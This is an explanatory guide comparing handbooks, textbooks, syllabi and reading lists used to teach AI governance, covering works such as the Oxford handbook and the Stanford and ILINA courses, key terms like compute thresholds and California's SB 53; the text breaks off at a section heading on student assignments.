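# Handbooks, syllabi and reading lists for teaching AI governance

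## What AI governance courses teach and what they teach it from

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, standards, company rules and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The term also refers to the study of these things, which universities, research institutes and non-profit groups now teach to students, officials and people considering a career change. The field has no standard curriculum. Two courses with almost the same title can share almost no readings, so anyone choosing between them has to check what each one covers.

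The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, gave the ambiguous word "governance" two definitions. In the descriptive sense, it means the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies and institutions as well as laws. In the normative sense, it means good processes of this kind, usually ones that are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. A class can study a country's AI rules in the descriptive sense without approving of them, but a class that uses the normative sense has already settled what the rules are for, or ought to have debated it.

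### Three subjects under one name

Public policy for frontier AI concerns today's most capable general-purpose models, and the governments and companies that decide how to build and release them. BlueDot currently teaches the subject in *Frontier AI Governance*, a free online course that draws heavily on American cases and also covers Britain, the EU, China and international coordination. The organisers tell applicants that it is not a course on corporate compliance or a firm's internal rules for using AI.

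Schiff and Shankar's (2026) Purdue University course, *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI*, teaches what BlueDot leaves out. Each student picks a publicly traded company, acts as its AI governance lead, and writes a 10- to 12-page strategy for the board, covering procurement, impact assessments and accountability. The course covers the danger from very advanced AI mainly through an optional magazine profile of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in the last topic.

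The law and politics of AI in use is another subject. It covers discrimination, surveillance, lost or degraded work, and false information at elections, all resulting from systems that employers, police forces and platforms already run. A Notre Dame course set readings on the hidden workers behind AI systems and a case study of facial recognition. The harm has often already happened, and existing law, such as civil rights or privacy law, arguably covers it.

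Some courses combine subjects. The Stanford course *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) has a lecture on how large models work two days before one on bias and discrimination, and covers disinformation and privacy the week after. It can cover this range because its four instructors come from law, political science and computer science. A lone teacher who copies the schedule will have to teach some topics they don't know well.

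### Where the courses came from

Frontier policy became a taught subject through a research programme. In August 2018 Dafoe, who directed the research centre GovAI at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published an agenda for a field that GovAI described that year as "in its infancy". *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) distinguishes the study of the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI from AI safety, the field it is usually paired with, which covers the technical questions of how to build AI.

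Dafoe divided the work into three clusters and explained them by comparison with founding a city. The technical landscape covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what it would take to make it safe, which corresponds to the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the dealings between firms, governments, researchers and the public, whose motives conflict like those of a city's developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance is the master plan they might agree on. He called the technical cluster a foundation for the other two, which suggests that policy students need to learn some of the technology.

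The preface states that the agenda concentrates on extreme risks, is meant for readers who already give such risks priority, and strays into topics beyond the author's expertise. The agenda covers little law. Its table of contents has headings for inequality, public opinion, race dynamics and verification, but none for statutes or courts. In 2018 there was little legislation written specifically for AI. There is a good deal now, so a course that follows the old outline will cover too little of it.

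Teaching began informally, in reading groups. Markus Anderljung of GovAI drew up a list of nine topics with two or three readings each. An Oxford group from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good possible, covered one topic a week. Members read for about two hours, wrote notes in a shared document, then spent an hour on a call summarising and arguing about each piece. Five people came nearly every week. One participant concluded that the field was not the right career for them, which the organiser counted as a success.

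By about September 2021, Michael Aird, a researcher in the same movement, had compiled a list of such lists. He posted a copy as a comment on *List of AI safety courses and resources*, a similar compilation for technical safety by del Castillo, Leong and Woods. Aird knew of no standard textbook or online course of high quality, hoped that good lists could partly fill the gap, and was surprised at how many he found. He ranked the entries by a rough guess at their usefulness to a reader from effective altruism, so a law lecturer might rank them very differently. The top two are a curriculum on AI safety and a newsletter database that, he notes, bears more on technical safety than on governance.

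Lists like these age quickly. One early syllabus now opens with a note from its compiler, who calls it "pretty old" and "not that good" and recommends a newer one. The note is fair, since the later part of the syllabus is labelled "in flux" and a core topic presents the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI law as recent news, though it has long since become the AI Act.

### What each kind of material can do

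A handbook is an edited academic volume whose chapters, by different authors, survey a field, such as *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Its breadth helps teachers cover subjects outside their expertise. Someone trained in law, for example, can assign a specialist's chapter on international relations and trust its bibliography. But editors take years to assemble a handbook, so it is not a reliable source on the current state of a statute or a model.

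Anthologies collect argumentative essays. Persily co-edited one on AI and American democracy, *The Digitalist Papers*, and assigns his own essay from it alongside one by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Such essays are good for starting discussions but make poor background reading, because writers arguing a point seldom explain the basics.

Textbook chapters explain a subject in order and define its terms, and they stay useful longest when the subject changes slowly. The Stanford instructors use three chapters of a textbook on fairness in machine learning for their class on bias. Schiff and Shankar take chapters from four general books, on ethics, business, data literacy and the design of AI for human users. None of the four is a textbook on AI governance, so the instructors have to connect the material to governance themselves.

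A syllabus shows a teacher which readings a colleague chose, their order and length, and what assignments went with them. It is usually free, and it is the quickest way to see how someone else has divided the subject. But a reader cannot tell from it which texts the students misunderstood or which ones the lecturer dropped, and the class may not have followed the posted version. The Stanford instructors, for example, reserve the right to change readings until two weeks before each lecture.

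In a cohort course, a small group reads the same texts on a schedule and discusses them with a facilitator. BlueDot's course takes about 40 hours and has six units, each with a two-hour live discussion. This format may be more useful than any book to someone learning the subject, because it comes with deadlines and with people who disagree. People who want to teach the subject can't download the discussions, which are the most valuable part.

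An annotated reading list explains in a line or two why each title is included, and students can learn from the annotations themselves. The early syllabus with the apologetic note pairs an estimate by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with a reply to it. OpenAI estimated that the computing power behind leading models had doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, and its researchers took this as a reason to expect drastic improvement. The reply drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. The annotation presents these two technical posts as a disagreement for students to resolve. Even the best annotations, however, can't cover work published after the list was compiled.

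### Terms the readings take for granted

During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model performs well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, describes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text, and its loss measures how well it can compress that text, or equivalently, predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks, and it gets better at solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and honest assistant. Loss does not measure any of the improvement from this second stage, so a rule based on loss alone would miss part of what makes a finished model capable.

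Compute means the chips and computing work used to train and run models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Students confuse this with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention, because it correlates with capabilities and risks. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

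An evaluation is a structured test, run by the developer or an outside body, of what a model can do or tends to do. The value of an outside evaluation to the public depends on access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models and their risks, saw internal company data and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot see most of the grounds for those conclusions.

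Developers publish their own results in a system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The practice began voluntarily, but SB 53, a 2025 California statute, now requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. The statute's text is available as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

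SB 53 also shows the difference between a statute and a voluntary commitment, which a company can withdraw. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law now requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework, with civil penalties for violations, though each company still chooses much of the content. Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of corporate promises into accountability that the public can monitor and enforce.

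Export controls are government restrictions on what firms may send abroad. For AI, they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them, but they can also cover models. The US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, since abandoned, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it controlled.

### How much technology, and how much law and politics

SB 53 uses the same figure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. To judge whether this is a good rule, a student has to know whether the dangerous models are in fact above the threshold, which the definition alone can't show. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published in December by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the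 Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. A student who does not understand how better algorithms let a developer do more with fewer operations cannot tell whether this is a small defect in the rule or a fatal one.

Understanding the technical point changes nothing by itself. Someone also has to know that SB 53's heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that a state department must recommend to the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition. The department cannot make the change alone. The decision is then political. Anthropic backed SB 53 with the higher threshold and since June 2026 has argued for 10²⁵, a change that McCandlish expects to affect his own company more than most others. Whether legislators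 follow will depend on who else supports the lower threshold, who would bear the cost, and how credible people find a firm that asks for stricter regulation of itself.

A course has perhaps 40 hours, or one term, so it can't cover every subject in depth. Each hour spent on neural networks leaves one less for administrative law. The choice of materials largely determines how that time is divided, often before the teacher has thought about it.

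The discussion below starts with books, then covers university syllabi and online cohort courses. Next it considers how much technology to teach, followed by the units that depend on it, which cover statutes and cases, computing power, and international coordination. It ends with ways to check a finished syllabus for balance, age and workload, and a judgement of what the available materials do well and what they leave out.

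## Choosing a handbook, anthology or textbook

The obvious candidate for a course book is *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. It has seven editors and 49 chapters in nine sections, and the hardback came out in April 2024 at $220. Oxford University Press was already putting chapters online as each passed review when Princeton's library catalogued the book in February 2022. A chapter may therefore be cited as 2022, 2023 or 2024, and its author may have finished it even earlier.

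Buyers have few cheaper or newer versions to choose from. A German bookseller lists the e-book by Bullock and colleagues at €157.99. In October 2025 Oxford's Indian branch issued a 1,096-page hardback for the Indian market at 2,450 rupees, roughly an eighth of the American price. It lists the same 49 chapters as before, so it is not a new edition. Most students will have to read the book through a university library, though several authors have posted free drafts of their chapters.

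### What the nine sections cover

The editors work in public administration, international affairs, economics, philosophy and the politics of AI, and none holds a post in law or computer science. Purdue University's *Virtual Book Launch* (2024), a notice for an online launch, lists the authors' disciplines as political science, public policy, philosophy, sociology, history and economics, and also omits law and computing. That list slightly understates the range of contributors, since Bullock and colleagues did recruit some lawyers and a few people with technical jobs.

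The opening section is an overview in five chapters, most of them by people at research centres that study AI's long-term effects. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) point out that agreeing on a principle such as privacy settles very little. Most people would presumably give up some privacy for life-saving medical treatments, but they disagree about how much. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) writes that past technologies with many uses have usually transformed economies and armies, but slowly and unevenly. He thinks AI would bring unusually deep change if it replaced human labour in most fields, and compares this to the arrival of farming and of industry.

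Philosophers wrote nearly all of the second section, which has seven chapters on fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability, power, injustice and community. These chapters will probably age best. The third section, on building a regulatory system, has the most varied contributors. A practising lawyer writes on a permit scheme for AI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic writes on information markets. A chapter on "AI loyalty" has four authors, from physics, psychiatry, law and a forecasting company.

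Scholars of public administration dominate the fourth and fifth sections. The four chapters on frameworks are largely about public organisations and public values, though Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology contributes one on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise. The next five chapters cover automated administration, transparency, audits, ratings for bias, and AI in the policy cycle. The sixth section, "from the ground up", includes chapters on public opinion and the role of tech workers and, rather oddly, one by Toby Shevlane on how developers should control access to their models.

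Economists wrote most of the seventh section. Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, explains that the core models of economics long made it hard even to study a fall in the demand for labour, and that newer models give reason to take the threat more seriously. Lawyers are most numerous in the eighth section, on domestic policy, which covers social security decisions, surveillance, smart cities, health care and consumer finance. Two of the people who wrote the social security chapter worked for the US agency that makes those decisions. Political scientists wrote most of the ninth section, on international politics. Three of its seven chapters are about military matters, and the others include ones on the European Union, US-China relations and the role of the Global South.

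### Dafoe on lenses, institutions and races

The opening chapter is by Allan Dafoe, whose 2018 research agenda helped found the field. He argues that we can predict some of AI's effects by comparing it with older technologies, and proposes three comparisons.

As a general purpose technology, AI resembles steam or electricity. Such technologies make economies grow and displace some workers, who may resist. They also matter to armies, and their military uses are hard to separate from their civilian ones. As an information technology, AI is expensive to create and cheap to copy, which tends to concentrate markets in a few firms. It also gives an advantage to whoever can watch others more closely.

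The comparison with "intelligence technologies" is the least familiar. Dafoe means things such as markets, bureaucracies and a military general staff, which solve problems for people and can drift away from what those people wanted. On this view, controlling an AI system resembles controlling an army or a corporation, a problem societies have only partly solved. He concludes that technical work on controlling AI would benefit from people trained in social science. He also admits that this lens is the least developed in the literature, and asks readers to treat his claims as hypotheses.

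Dafoe then asks which institutions could govern AI. He starts from externalities, the effects of someone's actions on other people, and asks whether an institution that might manage them covers the right territory and subject, represents the people affected, and has the technical skill, administrative skill and power to change behaviour. For self-driving cars, he finds that traffic safety agencies nearly fit, but need new ways to test driving software and have to plan for someone hacking a whole fleet at once. This is the most reusable part of the chapter, because students can ask the same questions about any new AI agency.

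Adapting institutions is harder where society disagrees about the goal. Dafoe's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. If the true rates of reoffending differ between two groups and the software makes mistakes, it cannot have equal rates of false alarms, equal rates of missed cases, and scores that mean the same thing in both groups all at once. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and that decision cannot be made by mathematics alone.

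Rivalry between great powers is the hardest case. Dafoe models a race for powerful AI as a war of attrition, in which two players keep raising the risk until one gives up. Under simple assumptions, each player accepts an expected loss that averages a third of the value it places on winning. Suppose winning is worth V and nuclear war would bring a loss of L, both measured from the status quo. A player who accepts a probability *p* of nuclear war has an expected loss of *p* × L, so on average *p* = V/(3L). If winning would be as good as nuclear war would be bad, V equals L, and the player accepts on average a one-in-three chance of nuclear war.

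A class can learn a lot by analyzing this argument. The result depends heavily on the value of the prize. A leader who thought that winning was worth a tenth as much would accept a risk of about one in thirty. The one-third risk is also an average, although Dafoe's wording may suggest that it is a maximum, so a player who valued the prize unusually highly would accept a greater risk. Dafoe thinks that a real race could be worse than the model, because leaders may be overconfident, may not see how much risk the other side is taking, and may each believe that their own systems are the safe ones. He concludes that escaping the greatest risks may ultimately require strong global institutions, and that nobody has built anything comparable.

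### Chapters on economics, access and US–China relations

Dafoe writes about dangers on the scale of war, while *Harms of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoğlu (2023), covers what AI may do to consumers, workers and democracy if nobody regulates it. Acemoğlu says at the outset that his arguments are theoretical and that there is too little evidence to know how much the mechanisms he describes matter in practice.

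Acemoğlu's treatment of personal data shows the method. Economists often respond to worries about privacy by arguing that people will sell their data only if the payment makes up for the loss of privacy. Acemoğlu imagines a platform with two users whose data are so similar that either set reveals nearly everything about both people. One user cares little about privacy and sells. The other user then gains nothing by refusing, because the platform already knows about her, so she sells too, for almost nothing. But her data also reveal the first user's, which lowers the price of that user's data as well. The platform ends up with both sets of data for close to zero, however much the users value their privacy. A student who believes that consent solves the problem has to find a flaw in this example or give up the belief.

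Acemoğlu argues that firms automate too much because they do not bear the losses of the workers they displace. He also raises a less common worry, that people who hand more and more decisions to machines may get worse at making the ones they keep. He doubts that competition alone would fix these harms and thinks it could make some of them worse. He mentions war and misaligned superintelligence only briefly, partly because they are further from his expertise. Students who read this chapter alongside Dafoe's can see that two contributors to the same book disagree about what the field should worry about first.

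Shevlane's chapter, *Structured Access* (2022), is closer to engineering. He asks how a developer can let people use a model without letting them strip out its safeguards. His answer relies on a model being both information, in a file that anyone can copy, and a tool that does work. Publishing the file gives away both, but a developer who keeps it on a server can let people use the tool over the internet without giving them the file. The developer can then vet users, refuse some requests, watch for misuse and withdraw features that turn out to be dangerous.

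Withholding part of the information does not achieve the same thing. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. Shevlane recognises that publishing a model helps researchers and product developers who want to build on it. Shevlane also responds to the criticism that controlled access concentrates power in the companies that build AI, arguing that other bodies could make the decisions about access or that governments could regulate them. How convincing this is depends on whether such bodies exist, which a teacher could ask students to find out.

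In the section on international politics, Jeffrey Ding's chapter contrasts two views of the US–China relationship, technonationalism and technoglobalism. It pairs well with Dafoe's chapter, which models a race between exactly two players. In his talk *Bringing techno-globalism back*, Ding traced discussion of an AI arms race to the core assumption that the nation-state is the right unit for understanding technology. He wanted to revive the opposite view, that technology advances in a globalising world, without claiming that geography no longer matters. He later argued, in Good Authority's podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), that a country's lead depends less on inventing a technology than on spreading it through the economy.

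### What the Oxford handbook lacks

Judging by their titles, none of the 49 chapters is about how developers train a model or how AI chips work. The four closest to the technology cover explainability, system safety, audits and structured access, but even these treat technical methods as tools of governance. Shevlane, for instance, uses terms like "weights" and "loss functions", which a politics student will have to look up. No title mentions computing power, export controls or language models.

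The book's age is a bigger problem. Susskind's draft is from September 2021, Shevlane's from January 2022, and Whittlestone and Clarke's from June 2022, all before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Acemoğlu (2021) circulated his chapter as a working paper almost two years before Oxford put it online in July 2023. Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI then offered only to users it had approved. Dafoe reports a survey in which machine learning researchers gave human-level AI an 8% chance of arriving within a decade, and he describes a large American subsidy for chip factories as likely rather than already law.

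The EU published the final text of its AI Act in July 2024, three months after the hardback appeared. Legislators had added the rules for general-purpose models and the compute threshold to the Commission's 2021 proposal during the negotiations. A student who relies on the handbook's EU chapter will therefore miss the part of the Act that affects frontier developers most.

Some chapters have aged more than others. The philosophical chapters, Garfinkel's history and Acemoğlu's example of the two users hardly depend on recent events, but the chapters on domestic policy and international politics need to be paired with recent reading. For example, a teacher who assigns the chapter on the balance of power, which Michael Horowitz co-wrote, can pair it in the same week with a more recent article by Horowitz and Kahn, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. It reported after a meeting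 in A Coruña, Spain, that the US and China seemed increasingly detached from one of the main international dialogues on military AI.

In a review quoted by the publisher, Kevin Macnish calls the handbook "a fair starting point" for seeing how different disciplines approach the subject, and recommends it to undergraduates and newcomers. He seems right about its range, but newcomers will still need someone to explain the technology and tell them what has changed since it was published.

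### Other handbooks

The closest alternative from the same years is Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues' *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022 and free to read online. It has 28 chapters in eight parts and is mainly a law book, with chapters on liability, discrimination, data protection, antitrust, medical AI and the law of armed conflict, and one on China's rules by Weixing Shen and Yun Liu. Unlike the Oxford volume, it begins with an introduction to the technology that a beginner can use, though this chapter, by the roboticist Wolfram Burgard, is only eight pages long. The only other technical chapter, by Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo, is on automating the supervision of AI systems. Technical chapters therefore make up about 7% of the book, almost the same share as in the Oxford volume.

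This book also predates the final AI Act, so Thomas Burri's chapter on "the new regulation" discusses the Commission's proposal. For a course on European law, the obvious replacement is *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Nathalie Smuha and published in 2025 as a free PDF. It opens with a chapter by computer scientists and has one on the AI Act by Smuha and Karen Yeung. Its other legal chapters cover subjects such as data protection, liability and competition, mostly from a European point of view. It has much less on American law.

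*The Cambridge Handbook of the Governance of Technology* (Brownsword and Dimatteo, 2025) is a direct response to ChatGPT. It starts from the concerns that generative AI revived and the observation that companies and governments agree on the need for regulation but not on what it should look like. It covers the role of law in governing AI applications, so it suits law students who already know roughly what a language model is. At 306 pages, it is short for a handbook.

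One option for international courses is the *Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Its introduction (Furendal and Lundgren, 2026) defines the subject as the formal and informal arrangements through which people organise collective action beyond the nation state, which includes networks and norms as well as treaties. Matthijs Maas, who wrote the Oxford chapter on fitting regulation to technological change, has since published a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he argues that global institutions have to cope with changes in AI's uses and impacts, in international law itself and in the politics of AI rules. As a single-author book, it can develop one argument at length, which a handbook can't do.

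### Essays and textbooks

*The Digitalist Papers*, the 2024 anthology on American democracy that the Stanford course draws on, is free online but has no chapter that teaches the technology. A teacher who wants essays from a wider set of countries could add Laura Mahrenbach's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), though neither anthology will serve as the only text for a course. Mahrenbach's collection has pieces on China's approach, African sovereignty, and medium-sized countries caught between the US and China. It opens with a piece by Eva Erman and Markus Furendal on the difference between governing AI and governing with AI, which students often blur.

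Textbooks teach the basics better than handbooks or anthologies do. Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) is free to read online and has eight chapters. One explains the fundamentals of AI, another covers the safety of single systems, and the last covers governance. A student can therefore learn how neural networks learn and how governments might oversee AI from the same book. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce catastrophic risks, and the topics he chose reflect that focus. Teachers who care more about discrimination or labour law will need to add other material.

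The *AI Safety Atlas*, a free online textbook from the French safety centre CeSIA, goes further in the same direction. Most of its chapters are technical, covering subjects such as evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. An older copy of the governance chapter uses Dafoe's lenses to explain why the usual ways of regulating technology may fail for AI. For example, regulators can test a drug for its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Because the book is a website, CeSIA can revise it far more quickly than Oxford can revise a handbook. But a page may change during a term, so teachers may want to save a copy.

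*Governing AI* (Bakiner, 2026), a paperback primer, is the cheapest new printed book for beginners, at £32. It has 260 pages, about a quarter of the Oxford handbook's length. Bakiner, a scholar at Seattle University, wrote the whole book, so students will not have to learn a new vocabulary in every chapter.

The table compares the books a teacher is most likely to choose between. A chapter counts as technical if its main subject is how AI systems work, or how people make them safe or test their safety.

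| Book | Date | Price | Technical chapters | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford handbook (Bullock and colleagues) | 2024 | $220 | 4 of 49, no introduction | Politics and public policy students |
| Responsible AI (Voeneky and colleagues) | 2022 | Free | 2 of 28, with a short introduction | Law students comparing doctrines |
| *Law, Ethics and Policy of AI* | 2025 | Free | An opening introduction | Students of European law |
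| *The Digitalist Papers* | 2024 | Free | None | Seminars on American democracy |
| Hendrycks's textbook | 2024 | Free | 2 of 8 | Beginners in frontier policy |
| *AI Safety Atlas* (CeSIA) | Revised online | Free | Most | Students ready for technical detail |

### How teachers use these books

Teachers rarely assign these books in full. One unit of an earlier online course, BlueDot's *Foundations of AI Governance*, combined Dafoe's chapter with section 8.1 of Hendrycks's textbook and Ben Buchanan's paper on the "AI triad", his term for the algorithms, data and computing power that together produce an AI system's capabilities. The combination is sensible because Buchanan gives students a simple picture of the technology, Hendrycks introduces governance, and Dafoe supplies an argument to discuss. But BlueDot allowed an hour and a half for all three, and Dafoe's chapter alone fills about 20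 dense pages. A group new to the subject would do better to read his three lenses one week and his account of great-power races the next.

Kristian Repo reformatted Dafoe's chapter for the autumn 2025 cohort of a course called FAIS Governance, in a copy with a detailed table of contents. At least one course, then, still treated the chapter as core reading three years after its publication. The chapter is popular with teachers partly because of its content, and probably also because it is free, general and comes first in the book.

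Galatasaray University's *AI Law and Policy*, an elective undergraduate law course in Istanbul, meets for two hours a week and assigns eight of the 28 chapters in the Cambridge handbook on responsible AI. Three are for the week on data protection, and the other five are for the classes on liability, international efforts, the EU, China and the future. The course omits the handbook's introduction to the technology, by Burgard. For the class on what AI is, the teacher instead chose two texts on legal definitions, Stanford's yearly AI Index, and chapters from two other books, one of which explains basic AI concepts to legal scholars.

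That choice is reasonable, since law students need to know what a statute means by "AI system" before they can apply it. The treatment of the AI Act is weaker. The Act is a stated focus of the course, but the version online in March 2026 assigned Burri's chapter on the proposal and further readings on the draft stages, and did not list the final text. The teacher may well bring the final text to class, but a student who prepares from the list alone will learn rules that legislators later changed. The same can happen in any course that builds its legal weeks on handbook chapters.

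Both courses use a book for the topics it covers well and other sources for the rest. Purdue's course on organisational governance relies on its four general books, although two labs at the university hosted the Oxford handbook's launch. Teachers of company governance can get a week or two of readings from the handbooks, mainly Deborah Raji's Oxford chapter on audits and the Cambridge chapters on corporate executives and financial services.

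### Which book for which course

For a short course on frontier policy, the best base is Hendrycks's textbook, with Dafoe's and Shevlane's chapters added. The students probably come from many backgrounds and have little time, so they need one free book that explains the technology and its governance in the same terms. The Oxford handbook is not such a book. The *AI Safety Atlas* is the better base if most of the group can already program or if the course spends several weeks on evaluations. With either book, the teacher has to supply current law, because no textbook keeps up with it, and should include at least one author who doubts that extreme risks deserve priority. Acemoğlu's chapter comes close to meeting that need, since it concentrates on other harms.

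Smuha's Cambridge handbook is the best choice for a law school, at least where European law is the main subject. It is free, it covers the AI Act as adopted, and people who build AI systems wrote its technical introduction. The 2022 Cambridge volume is still useful for some topics, such as liability or Chinese regulation, if the teacher checks each chapter against current law. Teachers of an American course can use the chapters on ethics and comparative law, but will have to assemble their own statutes and cases.

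The Oxford handbook best suits a term-long course for students of politics or public policy whose library subscribes to it. These students have time for competing approaches, and the handbook includes more philosophers, economists and security specialists than any other book here. A good selection would start with Dafoe, Garfinkel and one or two of the philosophers, then move to Acemoğlu, Raji, Shevlane and Ding, and pair each with a recent article. The class should first spend a week on Hendrycks's chapter on AI fundamentals, so that students know what a model's weights are before they read Shevlane's argument about publishing them.

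## Adapting a syllabus from a university or research institute

A teacher using a handbook still has to decide the order of topics, how long to spend on each and what the students should write. A teacher who copies a syllabus adopts these decisions from it, along with the assumptions behind them about who the students are and how much time they have. Those assumptions vary a lot. One of the courses discussed here has four instructors from three disciplines, and another begins with a class on what a computer is.

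### Two ways to order the topics

Stanford's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* ran for ten weeks in autumn 2025, with two 90-minute lectures a week and no prerequisites. In the same year ILINA, an African AI safety programme, ran a 12-week seminar that assumed no background in law or computing. Cecil Abungu, who designed the seminar, gave nine weeks to governance and three to research methods (*ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*).

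| Week | Stanford | ILINA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival visions of AI; history of governing new technology | Computers and coding |
| 2 | How models work; bias | AI and deep learning |
| 3 | Democracy; privacy | Catastrophic risk |
| 4 | EU law; US law | Companies' safety policies |
| 5 | Other regions; labour and competition | Audits and evaluations |
| 6 | Hardware and energy; national security | How much evidence justifies stricter rules |
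| 7 | Governance inside companies; evaluations | Compute and training data |
| 8 | Data and access; copyright and free speech | What regulators can find out |
| 9 | AI agents; being human in an age of AI | Liability |
| 10 | Antitrust and defamation; ethics and the future | What research is for |
| 11 | | Choosing a research question |
| 12 | | Evidence, writing and promotion |

Persily and colleagues open with two incompatible forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe AI companies automating their own research and building superintelligent systems within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. According to Curl's lecture slides, *AI Policy and the Legal System*, they think that AI's effects on society depend more on how quickly people adopt it than on how quickly companies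 invent it, and that the outside world limits how well any system can forecast events or persuade people. Narayanan and Kapoor still think AI could transform society, as electricity did.

This is a good way to start, because the choice between the two forecasts affects almost every later topic. If Kokotajlo and colleagues are right, governments have little time and should probably concentrate on a handful of companies. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, the ordinary regulators of medicine, transport and banking have time to adapt, and their work matters more. The last lecture returns to the idea of AI as a normal technology, so a teacher can ask students which forecast they believe in week 1 and again in week 10. A class that meets in 2027 can also compare the scenario with what has happened.

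The pair leaves out the many people who expect AI to bring rapid change and welcome it. Curl calls them accelerationists, one of four camps he
 sorts by whether people think AI has a precedent and whether they think it is good or bad. The others are normalists, skeptics and "safetyists". None of Stanford's required reading for that day makes the accelerationist case. Essays by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the investor Marc Andreessen do, but they are only supplementary. A teacher should probably require an extract from one of them.

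After this opening, the Stanford course is a survey. Most lectures make sense on their own, so a teacher can drop copyright or labour. A few lectures depend on earlier ones. The lecture on US law includes two papers on compute thresholds, which students will struggle with if they missed the lecture on how models work, and the lecture on national security is easier to follow after the one on hardware.

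Abungu's seminar is more like a single argument. After two weeks on computing, participants ask whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and why that would be a moral problem. They look at what the leading companies have done about it and whether anyone should trust them. That leads them to ask how outsiders can check a company's claims, then how much evidence a government needs before it imposes stricter rules and who should have to provide it. They study particular tools, such as control over chips or liability for accidents, only after this.

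This order suits beginners, because each class takes up a question that the previous one raised, but it also makes the seminar harder to shorten. Without the class on evidence, for example, participants would learn about several policy tools without asking when a government is justified in using them. The seminar is also narrower, with no class on discrimination, labour or elections, so a teacher whose students care about those subjects would do better to start from Stanford's survey.

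Harvard Kennedy School's *DPI-685*, Foundations of AI Governance, is also a survey. It is an introductory course for students of law, computer science, social science or policy, and it covers nearly the same ground as Stanford's, from technical foundations through law in the EU, the US and elsewhere to labour markets, security and evaluations. Its topics also explicitly include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that do AI research on their own. Because the two courses cover such similar topics, a new teacher can treat their shared list as a reasonable default.

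The end of the Stanford syllabus is the part to copy most carefully. The lecture on antitrust and defamation mostly reuses earlier readings, and the instructors made the final lecture's long reading list by merging the lists from two other sessions. They were evidently still changing the course while teaching it, since one reading for December 1 is a newspaper article from November 12. Stanford Law School lists the course again for autumn 2026 with the same four teachers, so anyone copying it should look for the newer version first.

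### How much legal detail newcomers need

Abungu expects some people to find the ILINA topics "too legal" at first glance, and tells those who haven't studied law not to worry. Class discussions focus much less on technicalities than on the policy considerations and underlying logic, which Abungu regards as the most important parts of legal reasoning. Participants still have to read some law, since the classes on data and on information both assign articles of the EU's AI Act.

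This is a sensible choice for people who may go on to do research, but it would suit a compliance officer or a regulator less well. Someone can understand why a rule exists and still be unable to tell whether it applies to a particular company, because that usually depends on definitions and exceptions.

The seminar has no official focus on any jurisdiction, but Abungu says it refers most often to the US and the EU. Its required readings include no African statute, perhaps because the most relevant rules were elsewhere when Abungu chose the topics. The programme is still interested in African policy, and ILINA puts African AI policymaking first among the seven areas in which it wants to support governance projects by its next fellows.

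### What the students write

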